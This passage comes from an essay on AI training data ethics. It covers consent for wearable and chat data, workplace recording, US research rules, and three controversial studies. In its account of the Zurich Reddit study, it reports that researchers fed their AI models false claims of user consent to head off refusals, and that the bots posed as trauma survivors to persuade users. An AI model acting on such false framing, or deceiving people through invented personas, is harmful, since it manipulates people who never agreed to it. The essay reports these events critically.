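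- Developers who combine datasets should follow the strictest terms among them for the time being, especially where contributors ruled out commercial use.
- When nobody understands a model's risks well, developers should offer controlled access instead of releasing the weights.

They also want developers to specify what they will give back to the hospitals and communities that supplied the data, such as cheaper access for clinics with little money. They oppose making payment to individuals the norm, because it treats bodies as sources of income and may press poorer people to sell data they would rather keep private.

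The rule about the strictest terms is the most useful of these proposals, because it stops a developer from escaping a promise by adding more data. It could also mean that the terms of one small archive govern a model trained on fifty others. A developer could avoid that by leaving the archive out, which is usually fair, since those patients did set limits. More is lost when the archive holds most of the known cases of a rare disease.

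The exception's weak point is "robust justification", because Hanley and colleagues do not say how strong the reasons must be. If the developer decides for itself, the exception could cover almost any medical project, so an outside committee would be a better judge. Temple's patients might be very hard to reach after twenty years, especially because the hospital has removed their names from the public files. That is a serious reason for a committee to consider whether the work may go ahead without asking them.

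### A headband maker can ask

Headband makers have much less reason than web scrapers to avoid asking for consent. Research rules allow exceptions when consent would be impracticable to obtain, and developers who scrape the web make a similar argument, with some justification. A headband maker, however, can ask on screen, explain the request in a few sentences, store the answer, and leave out the recordings of anyone who refuses or doesn't reply. EEG also raises fewer problems with bystanders than forum threads or phone logs, since a headband records only the person wearing it.

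Judging by Interaxon's figures, a company could have enough data for training even if few users agreed. Interaxon had collected about 16.7 million hours of recordings by June 2025 and reportedly trained on about 50,000, or 0.3%. If one user in a hundred had agreed, and those users had recorded as much as the average, the company would have had about 167,000 hours, more than three times what it used. A company that wanted the whole collection would lose much more, but wanting more data does not make it impracticable to ask for consent.

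A better objection is that people who agree may differ from those who refuse. If users with depression declined more often, a model might work less well for them. But headband owners are already an unusual group, since they can afford the device and choose to wear it, so using all their data without consent would not give a representative sample either. The maker could compare the age, sex and sleep patterns of those who agree with those of all its users, then recruit volunteers from underrepresented groups.

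Asking for consent is harder when people have stopped using the product, because some will have changed their email address and a few will have died. A company can argue with some force that asking these people is impracticable, but that doesn't excuse it from asking current users. A company also shouldn't be able to delete names and addresses and then claim that it cannot find anyone, so it should ask for consent before it de-identifies the recordings.

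Even a perfect consent screen would not resolve every problem. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, argues in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* (2026) that regulators should look beyond individuals' data to the whole system of devices, models, cloud services and business practices. This could also protect people whose data was not used for training, such as employees whose company monitors them with a model trained entirely on data from willing customers.

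## Conversations with AI and recordings of work

When Marta asked an AI assistant how to get through a run of night shifts, she may have told it how little she sleeps, what she takes for it and whether she has made mistakes on the ward. A search engine would have received only a few words. The company that runs the assistant could easily have asked her permission to train on the conversation, but most developers train on chats unless the user objects.

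### What the privacy policies allow

King, Klyman and colleagues (*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, 2025) compared the policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, then followed its links and opened new accounts to see what else a user would come across. They collected 28 documents and coded them by hand, and a second team member checked each coder's work.

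The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy does not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Four companies appeared to train on teenagers' chats, though Google did so only if the teenagers opted in. Only Microsoft said it removed details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. The researchers needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices, and they think doing this may be practically impossible for an ordinary user.

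The study covers what companies wrote, so a developer that filters its chats without saying so would look worse than it is. King and colleagues are also inconsistent about Google, which they credit with a clear opt-out in a table but not in the text. Google's current notice describes one.

The table gives the companies' current descriptions of their consumer terms, except for two entries. The entry on OpenAI's data retention comes from the Stanford study, and the one on Meta's lack of an opt-out comes from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which examined the position of American users in November 2025.

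| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it train on chats unless the user acts? | Yes | Users must choose, but in 2025 the switch was already set to "On" for existing users | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Yes |
| How can a user refuse? | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | Switch off the training setting, or use an incognito chat | Turn off "Keep activity", or use a temporary chat | No general opt-out in the US |
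| How long does it keep chats? | Some indefinitely, as of May 2025 | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise normally 30 days | 18 months unless the user changes this, or 72 hours with the setting off | As long as Meta decides it needs them |
| What about business customers? | No training unless the organisation opts in | Separate commercial terms | Work accounts may have different terms | Meta may use messages that customers send to a business using its AI |

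Opting out of training does not always exclude all of a user's conversations. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, the entire conversation may be used for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats. Someone who clicks thumbs down is usually complaining about an answer and might not realise that the click also gives permission to use the conversation. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models its safety team uses, according to *Is my data used for model training?* (2026).

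Deletion also has limits. Google disconnects some chats from users' accounts and has people review them. It keeps these chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes her history, because it can no longer tell whose they are. Marta would face the same difficulty with these chats as with her de-identified phone logs.

Organisations get privacy by default, while individuals have to ask for it, even if they pay. King and colleagues describe a two-tier system that separates paying customers from everyone else, but OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists the paid Plus and Pro plans among those with training switched on. Organisations can also get more control over storage. Since November 2026, Anthropic's enterprise customers have been able to keep prompts and responses on their own servers when they use its Mythos and Fable models, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic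 softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

Companies have good reason to protect their trade secrets, but Marta's account of her mistakes at work could be just as damaging to her. In a business account, the organisation decides whether chats are used for training. If Marta's hospital gave her an OpenAI business account and opted in, its decision would cover her chats too.

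Meta has changed its terms the most since the Stanford study. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) describes a December 2025 policy under which Meta also records what other people tell its AI about a user. According to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026), Meta announced an Incognito Chat for its WhatsApp assistant in May 2026 and does not save those conversations. Anthropic's log of changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), shows that users could still control training after the July revision.

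### Opting in, opting out and new terms for old data

A company with an opt-in policy may train on a user's chats only after the user agrees, while one with an opt-out policy may do so unless the user objects. A company may also want to apply new terms to chats it already holds. The user wrote those chats before the terms changed, and so could not take the new terms into account when deciding what to type.

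Anthropic's change in 2025 combined parts of all three. It had previously trained only on the chats of users who opted in. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to accept new terms and choose whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. So Anthropic did not treat silence as agreement, and people who refused training could keep using Claude. But the news report *Anthropic users face a new choice* describes a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button above a much smaller training switch that was already set to "On". Someone who clicked "Accept" in a hurry could agree to training without considering it.

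Anthropic applied the change only to new or resumed chats, so most old conversations stayed under the old terms. But if a user resumes a chat, Anthropic may use the whole conversation. If Marta reopened a chat from the previous year to ask one more question, Anthropic could presumably use everything she had written in it.

Google's setting for audio and for video from its live conversations is off by default. A user who turns it on also allows the use of recordings that Google has already stored. This is a fair way to ask for consent to use old data, provided that people notice the sentence explaining it.

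In February 2024 the FTC warned about companies that quietly change their terms without asking customers. It has held this position since at least 2004, when it settled with Gateway Learning, the seller of a children's reading programme. The FTC alleged that Gateway had promised not to share customers' details, rented those details to marketers anyway, and then rewrote its policy to cover information it already held. The settlement required Gateway to get customers' express agreement before sharing that older information. In 2023 the FTC brought a similar complaint against 1Health, a genetic testing company that had widened the range of businesses it might share data with and had not told people who had already sent in their DNA.

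Under this approach, a notice that users are unlikely to see does not release a company from its earlier promise. But the warning is not a regulation, and King and colleagues noted in 2025 that the FTC had not yet acted against any large language model developer over privacy.

European law is stricter about what counts as consent. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, and a switch already set to "On" seems much the same. This only matters if a company relies on consent. The companies in the Stanford study that mentioned the GDPR all claimed legitimate interest instead. Google still claims legitimate interest for training on chats, but it relies on consent for audio and live recordings.

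Legitimate interest alone would not cover the health details in Marta's chat. The EDPB is lenient about sensitive data collected by accident, but a chat company has a weaker claim to that leniency than a scraper does, because it can expect people to ask about their health and can ask them for explicit consent.

### How much a default changes

In a experiment published in 2002, Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. About 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to do so, while about 96% ended up on the list when they had to tick a box to refuse. The stakes were low, and people might take more care over their conversations with AI, but Christine Utz and colleagues also found a large effect on a real German website in 2019. They estimated from tests with more than 80,000 visitors that fewer than 0.1% would actively agree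 to third-party cookies if refusal were the default.

King and colleagues expect defaults to be just as powerful for chats, but they do not report how many users opt out. They also object to OpenAI's label for the switch, "Improve the model for everyone", because it makes refusing seem selfish. The label is true, since real conversations do help developers find and fix a model's mistakes, but it leaves out what the user might lose.

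People who leave a box unticked are no more expressing a view than people who leave a pre-ticked box alone. A low opt-in rate in such experiments is therefore poor evidence that users object to training, just as a low opt-out rate is poor evidence that they agree to it. Anthropic's pop-up would have been fairer and much more informative if it had offered two equal buttons with neither preselected.

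### From chats to keystrokes

Developers also want data on how people use computers, because they are building agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as filling in forms or booking travel. Consumer products already supply some of this data. Gemini takes screenshots when it operates an Android app for a user. If "Keep activity" is on, Google's reviewers examine these screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services. OpenAI has separate controls for training on the full environments in which its coding tool Codex works, so opting out in ChatGPT does not change them.

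An employer can record far more. In April 2026 Meta announced that a tool called the Model Capability Initiative would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models. Meta said agents "need real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). It also said it would not use the data for any other purpose. More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against the tool. According to an internal memo seen by the BBC, Meta then let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Later in June it paused the programme while it investigated security concerns, with no known restart date (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*).

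Making recordings can also be a worker's whole job. In November 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* described workers at Objectways, a data-labelling company in southern India, who wear cameras on their heads and fold towels repeatedly so that developers can train robots on the video.

Meta gave its staff a clearer purpose than many of the sensor researchers gave their volunteers, but the staff's consent was not fully voluntary. An employee can pause recording for 30 minutes to check a bank account, but must remember to press the button first. A manager can refuse a request for an exemption, and an employee may worry about how asking will look.

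### Does an employer's request spoil consent?

The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent treat employees' consent as a problem because people who depend on an employer for their income may fear the consequences of refusing. The guidelines allow exceptions, such as when a film crew wants to film part of an office and the employer offers anyone who objects an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building, without penalty. Consent can be freely given in that case because an employee who refuses only has to move to another desk.

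Meta could have met a similar standard by recording only employees who signed up and having someone outside their management chain keep the list of volunteers. It would have collected less data, and perhaps less varied data, but a company with tens of thousands of employees could probably have found enough volunteers to learn how people use software such as spreadsheets.

One objector would have had little influence, but the petition's 1,500 objectors won concessions within weeks. Some countries give workers a collective say before recording begins. In Germany, an employer generally needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The council can negotiate how the employer may use the logs, which few employees could do alone. But a majority may accept terms that some colleagues would have refused,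 so the council's agreement should not replace each person's right to say no.

### Does pay make consent better?

Paying people who are recorded makes the exchange fairer, because they should share in the value the company gains, but it does not help them understand what a model might learn from the recording. The Belmont Report distinguishes coercion, which involves a threat, from undue influence, which can come from an offer so large that it distorts someone's judgement. In 2021, Scott Halpern and colleagues tested for undue influence by offering patients up to $500 to join two real clinical trials. The payments raised enrolment in one trial but not the other, and the researchers found no evidence that they made people disregard the risks. Modest payments therefore seem compatible with valid consent, at least when refusing leaves people no worse off than before.

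That condition often fails at work. If Meta offered a monthly bonus for being recorded, an employee could decline it and keep her salary, but an Objectways worker who declines to be recorded has to turn down the job as well. How freely she can do that depends on what other work is available nearby. She does at least know when the camera is running and roughly what the video is for, which is more than some participants in the phone studies knew.

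People with the fewest alternatives may also face the most intrusive recording. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press that workers with the least power are often "testing grounds" for intrusive monitoring (*As workplace surveillance grows*, Bussewitz, 2026). Negrón was describing workplace monitoring in general. The article also cites an investigation by three American universities, which found that common monitoring programs had shared workers' names and email addresses with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. An employer that promises to use recordings only for training would need to make sure its suppliers keep that promise too.

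### Colleagues, patients and customers

Pay and works councils do little to protect the other people in a recording. Bussewitz describes a pharmacist whose employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments with patients who had diabetes or heart disease. If that employer had also logged her keystrokes to train an agent, the log could have contained her notes on patients' symptoms and medicines. The patients would not have been parties to her employment contract, and would have had no reason to expect that seeing a pharmacist would help to train software.

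Chats raise the same problem on a smaller scale. According to the digital rights group EFF, if a friend of Marta's addresses Meta's assistant in their WhatsApp conversation, Meta can use that part of the exchange for training. WhatsApp has a setting that restricts this, but it is off by default and applies to one chat at a time. Google asks users to get permission before they record other people in a live conversation. This is good advice, but it leaves the duty with users, who are poorly placed to explain how Google trains its models.

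As in the sensor studies, the most reliable protection is to record less. An employer could switch off logging in any program that holds customers' records, or ask volunteers to perform the same tasks with invented patients. The towel videos show that staging can work well, because a worker can fold towels at a table without recording anyone else. Meta would object that staged work is less realistic, which is probably true for some tasks, since it can leave out interruptions such as a patient calling back during an appointment. But that loss of realism would affect the company that wants the agent, while recording real appointments puts patients at risk without asking them.

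## Whether people in training data are owed what research subjects are owed

Under American research law, most people whose data train AI models are not research subjects. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Section 46.102 also defines a human subject, as a living person about whom a researcher does either of two things:

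- obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses or analyses it;
- obtains, uses, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

An intervention can be a physical procedure, such as drawing blood, or a change to someone's surroundings for research purposes. Information is private if it records behaviour that someone reasonably expects nobody to observe, or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and reasonably expects it not to be made public, as with a medical record.

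Section 46.104(d)(4) of the US Common Rule exempts some research on existing information, even if it is private and identifiable. Researchers do not need consent if the information is publicly available, or if they record it in a way that hides whose it is, never contact the people and never try to re-identify them (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018).

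The Common Rule applies only to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it usually doesn't cover a company that funds its own research. Relias Media's *Special Report* on a Facebook experiment notes that a company can also come under federal oversight by applying to market a drug or medical device. A company selling a headband to diagnose epilepsy might therefore have to follow research rules that do not bind a maker of sleep gadgets. Many universities apply the Common Rule to all their research on people, whoever funds it, according to Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014).

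### A forum thread and a sleep recording

Suppose an American university with a federal grant trained one model on Marta's forum thread and another on recordings it obtained from the maker of her headband.

| Question | Forum thread | Headband recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers interact with Marta? | No, a crawler copied the page | No, they received files that the maker already had |
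| Is the information private? | Probably not, because she posted it where anyone could read it | Yes, because she supplied it for a sleep report |
| Is it identifiable? | Possibly, through her username | Probably not, if the files carry a code and only the maker has the key |
| Do the researchers need her consent? | Probably not, and the exemption for public information would apply anyway | Probably not, because the rule covers private information only if it is identifiable |

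The second column would change if the university had recruited Marta and given her a headband. The rule covers information that researchers obtain by interacting with someone, even if they store it under a code, according to *Coded Private Information or Biospecimens Used in Research* (2018), guidance from the Office for Human Research Protections. The same night's recording could therefore bring all of the research duties or none, depending on who gave her the headband.

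The answer for the forum thread is less certain than it looks. *FAQs from Applicants*, an archived National Institutes of Health page about the older version of the rule, explains that "publicly available" was meant to cover sources such as census data, which a thread about one woman's insomnia does not much resemble. The definition of a human subject also includes people about whom a researcher generates private information. If the university used a model to estimate from the thread whether Marta was depressed, the estimate would be new, unpublished information about her. An ethics board could reasonably ask to review that project, though it might not have to.

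A company that trained the same models with its own money could ignore all these questions. It might also say it was building a product rather than contributing to knowledge.

Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford argue in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (2016) that the rule is mistaken because it is based on what kind of data researchers obtain and how they obtain it, when the risk to people depends on what researchers do with the data. One of their examples is a 2016 study that used a police method for locating serial criminals to test a newspaper's claim about the identity of the street artist Banksy. The researchers compared the locations of Banksy's artworks with the former addresses of the man it named, his wife's addresses and the places where he probably went to school and played football. They said they had respected the family's privacy by using only public data.

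Metcalf and Crawford criticised a 2015 draft of the current rule. The draft would have excluded most research on public datasets from review altogether. The final version exempts such research instead, but their criticism still largely applies because researchers can use identifiable public information without consent.

### Three studies that people objected to

In January 2012 Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw for a week to test whether moods spread online. For some users it left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others some that contained negative words. A control group for each version lost posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the study in 2014, and they treated users' acceptance of Facebook's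 data use policy as informed consent.

No independent ethics board reviewed the experiment before Facebook ran it, as far as the public record shows. Hancock worked at Cornell University. According to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*, the university's board decided it did not need to review the project because Facebook had conducted the research and Hancock had seen only results. Yet the paper lists Hancock and Guillory, then a Cornell graduate student, among the people who designed the research. Retraction Watch recounts that the paper's editor told *The Atlantic* the authors had described Cornell as approving the use of a "pre-existing dataset".

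The journal did not retract the paper. Its editor-in-chief wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. But he was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

Facebook then set up an internal panel of researchers, engineers, lawyers and privacy staff. Schroepfer (2014), the company's chief technology officer, announced in *Research at Facebook* that studies of deeply personal matters, such as emotions, would get an enhanced review. But nobody outside the company would take part, according to Fox News' *Facebook tightens research guidelines*. *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (The Laboratorium, 2014) reports that by July 2014 Cornell had promised the government that it would apply the Common Rule only to federally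 funded research.

In the second case, which involved no experiment, a group of Danish researchers published data in May 2016 that they had scraped from nearly 70,000 profiles on the dating site OkCupid, including usernames, drug use and sexual preferences. They argued in a draft paper that the data were already public, so the release "merely presents it in a more useful form". The data were only partly public. According to *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users* (Hackett, 2016), anyone could find the profiles through Google, but only logged-in users who had answered the same questions could see people's answers.

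There is no report of an ethics review. Emil Kirkegaard, who led the project as a master's student at Aarhus University, said the group had worked in its spare time, and the university disowned the project. Kirkegaard also edited the journal the group submitted its paper to. According to Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016), the website hosting the data had them put behind a password, then removed them after its own investigation, on the same day that OkCupid filed a copyright claim. By then, people had downloaded the file and were sharing copies (Markham, *OkCupid data release fiasco*, 2016).

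In the third case, an ethics committee did review the study. Researchers at the University of Zurich spent four months posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. The Decoder counted 1,783 comments. The bots' personas included a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. For some comments, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

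The researchers also told the models that users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, as The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports. The users had done neither. The researchers evidently expected that the models might otherwise refuse the task.

Zurich's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but these were not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the principal investigator received a warning, but the university stood by its approval, Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. The researchers decided not to publish their results. Reddit said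 it would take legal action, and the university promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

The Common Rule probably covered none of the three studies, because Facebook paid for its own experiment and the other two were European projects with no known American funding. But a Facebook user had the same reason to object to a week of altered posts whoever paid for the experiment. The government can reasonably attach conditions to research it funds, but privately funded research can also harm people. Public anger does not prove that a study was wrong either, and the effect on Facebook users' words was tiny. An argument about what AI developers owe people should therefore not depend on funding or on how many people complained.

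### The argument for similar duties

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers have duties to the people they study because research can affect those people's interests in control, safety and fair treatment.
2. Training an AI model can affect the same interests.
3. No difference between research and AI training cancels the duties.
4. Therefore AI developers have comparable duties to the people whose data they use.

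The three interests roughly match the Belmont Report's principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Comparable duties need not be identical, so a developer might owe Marta an honest account of what it is doing without owing her a signed consent form.

### Research ethics can protect people too much

Critics of the first premise can point out that research rules often protect people from things that don't threaten them. Metcalf and Crawford describe a study in which doctors followed a checklist of accepted practices when inserting catheters in intensive care. The checklist saved 1,500 lives and $200 million in 18 months, but the research team faced penalties for not obtaining consent from every patient and practitioner. A hospital that adopted the same checklist without studying the results would not have needed their consent.

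The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and her co-authors made a similar complaint about the reaction to Facebook's experiment. They warned in *Nature* of a "chilling effect on valuable research", as IU McKinney School of Law reports. Meyer has also argued that people scrutinise an experiment while ignoring the untested practice it is meant to improve. Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, also without asking them. When Facebook created its panel, a commentary from the Petrie-Flom Center (2014), which studies health law at Harvard, noted that ethics boards are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, and expressed concern that companies were importing an unhealthy system.

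These are good reasons not to make an AI developer seek a committee's approval for every training run, but weaker reasons to doubt the duties themselves. The patients in intensive care had a strong interest in safe catheters and hardly any interest in refusing a checklist, so asking each of them for consent protected very little. Marta has a real interest in deciding whether a company studies her brain activity, so a sensible rule would treat her case differently.

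Meyer's point about untested practices can also support the argument for similar duties. If ordinary practice deserves as much scrutiny as an experiment, a company should not avoid scrutiny by calling AI training routine product development. A university may currently need an ethics board's approval to interview people about an assistant, while the company can train the assistant on their chats without such approval.

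### One person's share is tiny

Training can affect the interests that research duties protect. Muse's users lost some control when Interaxon trained a model on their recordings without explicitly telling them. A model that reveals someone's address can make them less safe. It may be unfair for a company to profit from many people's data when the resulting product works badly for some of them.

The best objection to the second premise is that no one person's data make a noticeable difference. Suppose Marta has written 50,000 words online over the years, which is about 67,000 tokens, and a developer includes all of them in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Her share is

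67,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000045

or about 4.5 tokens in every billion. If the developer left her out, nobody could tell the difference from the model's ordinary answers. If it earned €10 billion from the model and divided all of it among writers by the number of tokens, she would receive about €45.

This is a strong reply to someone who says that Marta deserves a large payment or a veto over the whole model. But she may still have a claim to privacy, because privacy does not depend on her share of the corpus. In 2013 New York City's taxi regulator released records of 173 million rides, with codes in place of the drivers' licence numbers. Each ride was about 6 billionths of the dataset, close to Marta's share of the corpus. Yet people soon recovered the licence numbers, which could reveal a driver's annual income, and an analyst combined the records with celebrity blogs to trace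 well-known actors' journeys, as Metcalf and Crawford recount.

The comparison is limited because a dataset keeps every ride, while a model retains only some of its training text. For most of what Marta wrote, the risk from the model may be negligible. But the company also holds the corpus, which can leak. Memorisation also depends more on how often a passage appears or how distinctive it is than on how much its author wrote. If a model can reproduce someone's address, the danger to that person is the same whatever the size of the corpus.

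Researchers do not base what they owe participants on each person's share of the sample either. Each person in Facebook's experiment made up about 1.5 millionths of the sample, and removing one would not have changed the result. Nobody would conclude that a medical trial owes each participant less as it recruits more of them. A small share also makes a refusal easier to respect, because a developer that honours Marta's objection loses only 4.5 billionths of its corpus.

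Collective harm is a separate problem. Metcalf and Crawford describe a Brazilian study that linked a financial institution's records with Twitter profiles and found that people with similar access to credit tended to be connected to each other. A lender could use such a pattern to judge an applicant by her friends. No single profile would affect the pattern much, and the applicant might never have used Twitter. If a company owed nothing to anyone whose data made a negligible difference, it could build such a system from millions of people's data without owing anything to any of them.

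Individual consent does little about this harm, because Marta's refusal would not protect the applicant. Current ethics review might not help either. Under the Common Rule, boards are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying research findings, such as effects on public policy, as risks of the research. A board that followed this rule could approve a model that predicts depression without considering what an insurer might do with it. This is one of the largest gaps in research review, and developers who copied the process exactly would inherit it.

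### Nobody does anything to the people in the data

Three objections to the third premise concern differences between research and AI training. The first is that a developer that trains a model on old posts does not touch, deceive or even contact the people who wrote them. Facebook altered what its users saw, and the Zurich study used bots to deceive people. An AI company could reasonably say that the complaints about those studies do not apply to pretraining.

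The Zurich study provides some support for this view. The researchers trained one version of their bot on comments that forum members had written before the experiment. But The Decoder's summary of the controversy says that the moderators were most critical of the personalised comments and the lack of consent, and it does not mention this training.

However, the OkCupid researchers did not contact anyone either, and their release still exposed people. Annette Markham, who taught at Aarhus, responded to the claim that the data were already public by saying that "data comes from people". The Common Rule's second definition of a human subject also gives researchers duties when they study identifiable private information without any intervention. So the lack of contact removes some duties but not all of them. For example, a developer does not need to watch Marta for side effects while it trains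 a model on her thread.

A trained model may also later affect the people in its data. If the headband maker trains a model to detect depression and then runs it on Marta's recordings, the maker learns something about her that she may not know. Metcalf and Crawford ask whether such a prediction should count as an intervention. It seems reasonable to count it as one if someone acts on it, for instance by sending her a warning or raising her premium. For chats, the objection is weak even before any prediction is made, because the company's assistant interacts with Marta in every conversation.

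### Learning from text is like reading

Someone who finds Marta's thread can learn from it, remember it and later write a book about insomnia, all without asking her. Defenders of AI training argue that a model does much the same. Even the Common Rule's definition of research excludes journalism, biography and history that focus on particular people.

Much of what a language model learns does fit this comparison. From Marta's thread it might learn how French speakers phrase a question or which words often appear near "night shift". She has no plausible interest in preventing that, any more than she could forbid a reader to pick up an expression from her. Requiring consent for this kind of learning would protect nothing she cares about.

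The comparison works less well for what the thread reveals about Marta. People can tolerate being read by strangers partly because each stranger reads little and forgets most of it. A developer copies billions of pages, keeps them and may offer the resulting model to millions of customers. The difference also matters under contextual integrity because the thread's readers and the developer receive it on different terms. Journalists and biographers are also accountable for what they publish. If a biographer wrote about Marta, she could find the book, read it and dispute its claims, but she cannot find out what a model has retained.

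A person needs permission to read a stranger's chats with an assistant or a year of her brain recordings, so comparing AI training to human reading doesn't justify companies training on them without it. The comparison applies only to public writing, and even there it is a stronger argument for learning general patterns than for reproducing personal details.

### The benefits are widely shared

AI may help Marta as well as the company. An assistant could explain her treatment, and a better sleep model could help a doctor diagnose her insomnia correctly. If nearly everyone benefits from models that need nearly everyone's data, people may have some duty to contribute, or at least no strong complaint when a company uses their forum posts.

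Medical research has wide benefits too, but under research ethics they do not replace consent. A vaccine trial might save millions of lives, but the researchers may not inject people who have refused to join. They have to show that the benefits justify the risks and also ask for agreement. Benefits matter more when the risk is slight and asking is impossible, and an ethics board can sometimes waive consent in such cases, but this does not excuse a company that could easily ask and prefers not to.

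The Belmont principle of justice also covers how benefits are shared. Marta may gain from a free assistant, but she could lose much more if an insurer uses a model to raise her premiums. A developer that cites public benefit to justify using people's data should therefore be willing to show who benefits and to rule out uses that mainly harm the people whose data it took. The argument for a general duty to contribute data is much weaker if the model serves only paying customers.

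Developers also have a practical reason to accept limits. Metcalf and Crawford see research rules as an imperfect way of building trust between researchers and the people they study, and without that trust researchers could do little. AI companies have been able to collect data without it. They may need it more for wearables, because people can stop wearing a headband, whereas Marta cannot take back a forum thread that a crawler has already copied.

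### Which duties apply to which data

Together, the objections show that the duties should vary with the data, though none defeats the whole argument. The reading objection is strong for public writing but fails for private recordings. A device maker can also ask for consent much more easily than a web scraper can.

| Data | Consent before training | Purpose and later use | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
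| Public web pages | Not from every writer, but the developer should respect objections and exclude plainly private documents | Describe the model's capabilities and avoid using the data to profile the writers | Name sources precisely and test whether the model reproduces personal details |
| Chats with an assistant | Yes, through a free choice with no preselected answer | Keep to the uses that the company explained | Let people use the assistant if they refuse, and protect others whom they mention |
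| Wearable recordings | Yes, with a separate choice for each substantially different use | Set firm limits on what the model may infer and who may use it | Secure the recordings and make refusal possible without loss of service |
| Old research datasets | Yes, if the original consent does not cover the new use and the participants can be reached | Follow the promises that the first researchers made | Pass on the terms with the data, and seek independent review if nobody can reach the participants |

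The weaker duty for web pages should not extend to everything a crawler can reach. The child in the hospital bed, whose picture Hong and colleagues found in CommonPool, did not publish it, so using the picture is not comparable to reading a willing author. The comparison also fails for the OkCupid answers, which users had shown only to other members who answered the same questions. A developer that cannot ask such people for consent should exclude their material when it recognises it. Filters will miss some of this material, so the duty is to make a serious effort, which a developer can demonstrate by publishing its filters' error rates.

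For wearables, the strongest duties would also burden developers least relative to what they protect, because makers can easily ask users for consent. A company that loses some data because users refuse has not been treated unjustly, just as a university is not treated unjustly when people decline to join a study.

Old research data are harder to judge because the participants consented, but to a different study. If Marta's university can still reach her, it should write to her before letting the laboratory use her logs. If it can't, an independent committee should decide whether the new work is close enough to what she agreed to.

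## When data may be used without each person's consent

Ethics boards regularly let researchers study people who never agreed to it. A hospital team that wants to know why some stroke patients die cannot ask the patients who died, and insisting on their consent would stop the work without protecting anyone. Researchers call this permission a waiver of consent. To grant one in the United States, a board must find that the study meets all five criteria in section 46.116(f)(3) of the Common Rule, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) sets out:

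1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the people studied.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the research without having it in identifiable form.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give people further relevant information afterwards.

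Few AI companies have to meet these criteria, but the criteria set out in some detail when research ethics allows people's data to be used without their consent. Suppose a board had to apply them to a general web corpus that includes Marta's thread, and to her headband maker's archive of recordings.

| Criterion | General web corpus | Headband maker's archive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Depends on filtering and on tests for memorisation | Depends on what the company infers and who sees it |
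| Impracticable without a waiver | Probably passes for a broad model but not for a narrow one | Fails for current customers, may pass for some former ones |
| Identifiable form needed | Fails for details such as phone numbers, passes for much ordinary text | Fails if the files carry names, which training does not need |
| No adverse effect on rights and welfare | Depends on the site and on whether people can object | Fails where the law gives customers a right to be asked |
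| Information afterwards | Passes if the developer publishes a searchable list of pages | Passes easily, because the company can send an email |

### How the two datasets fare

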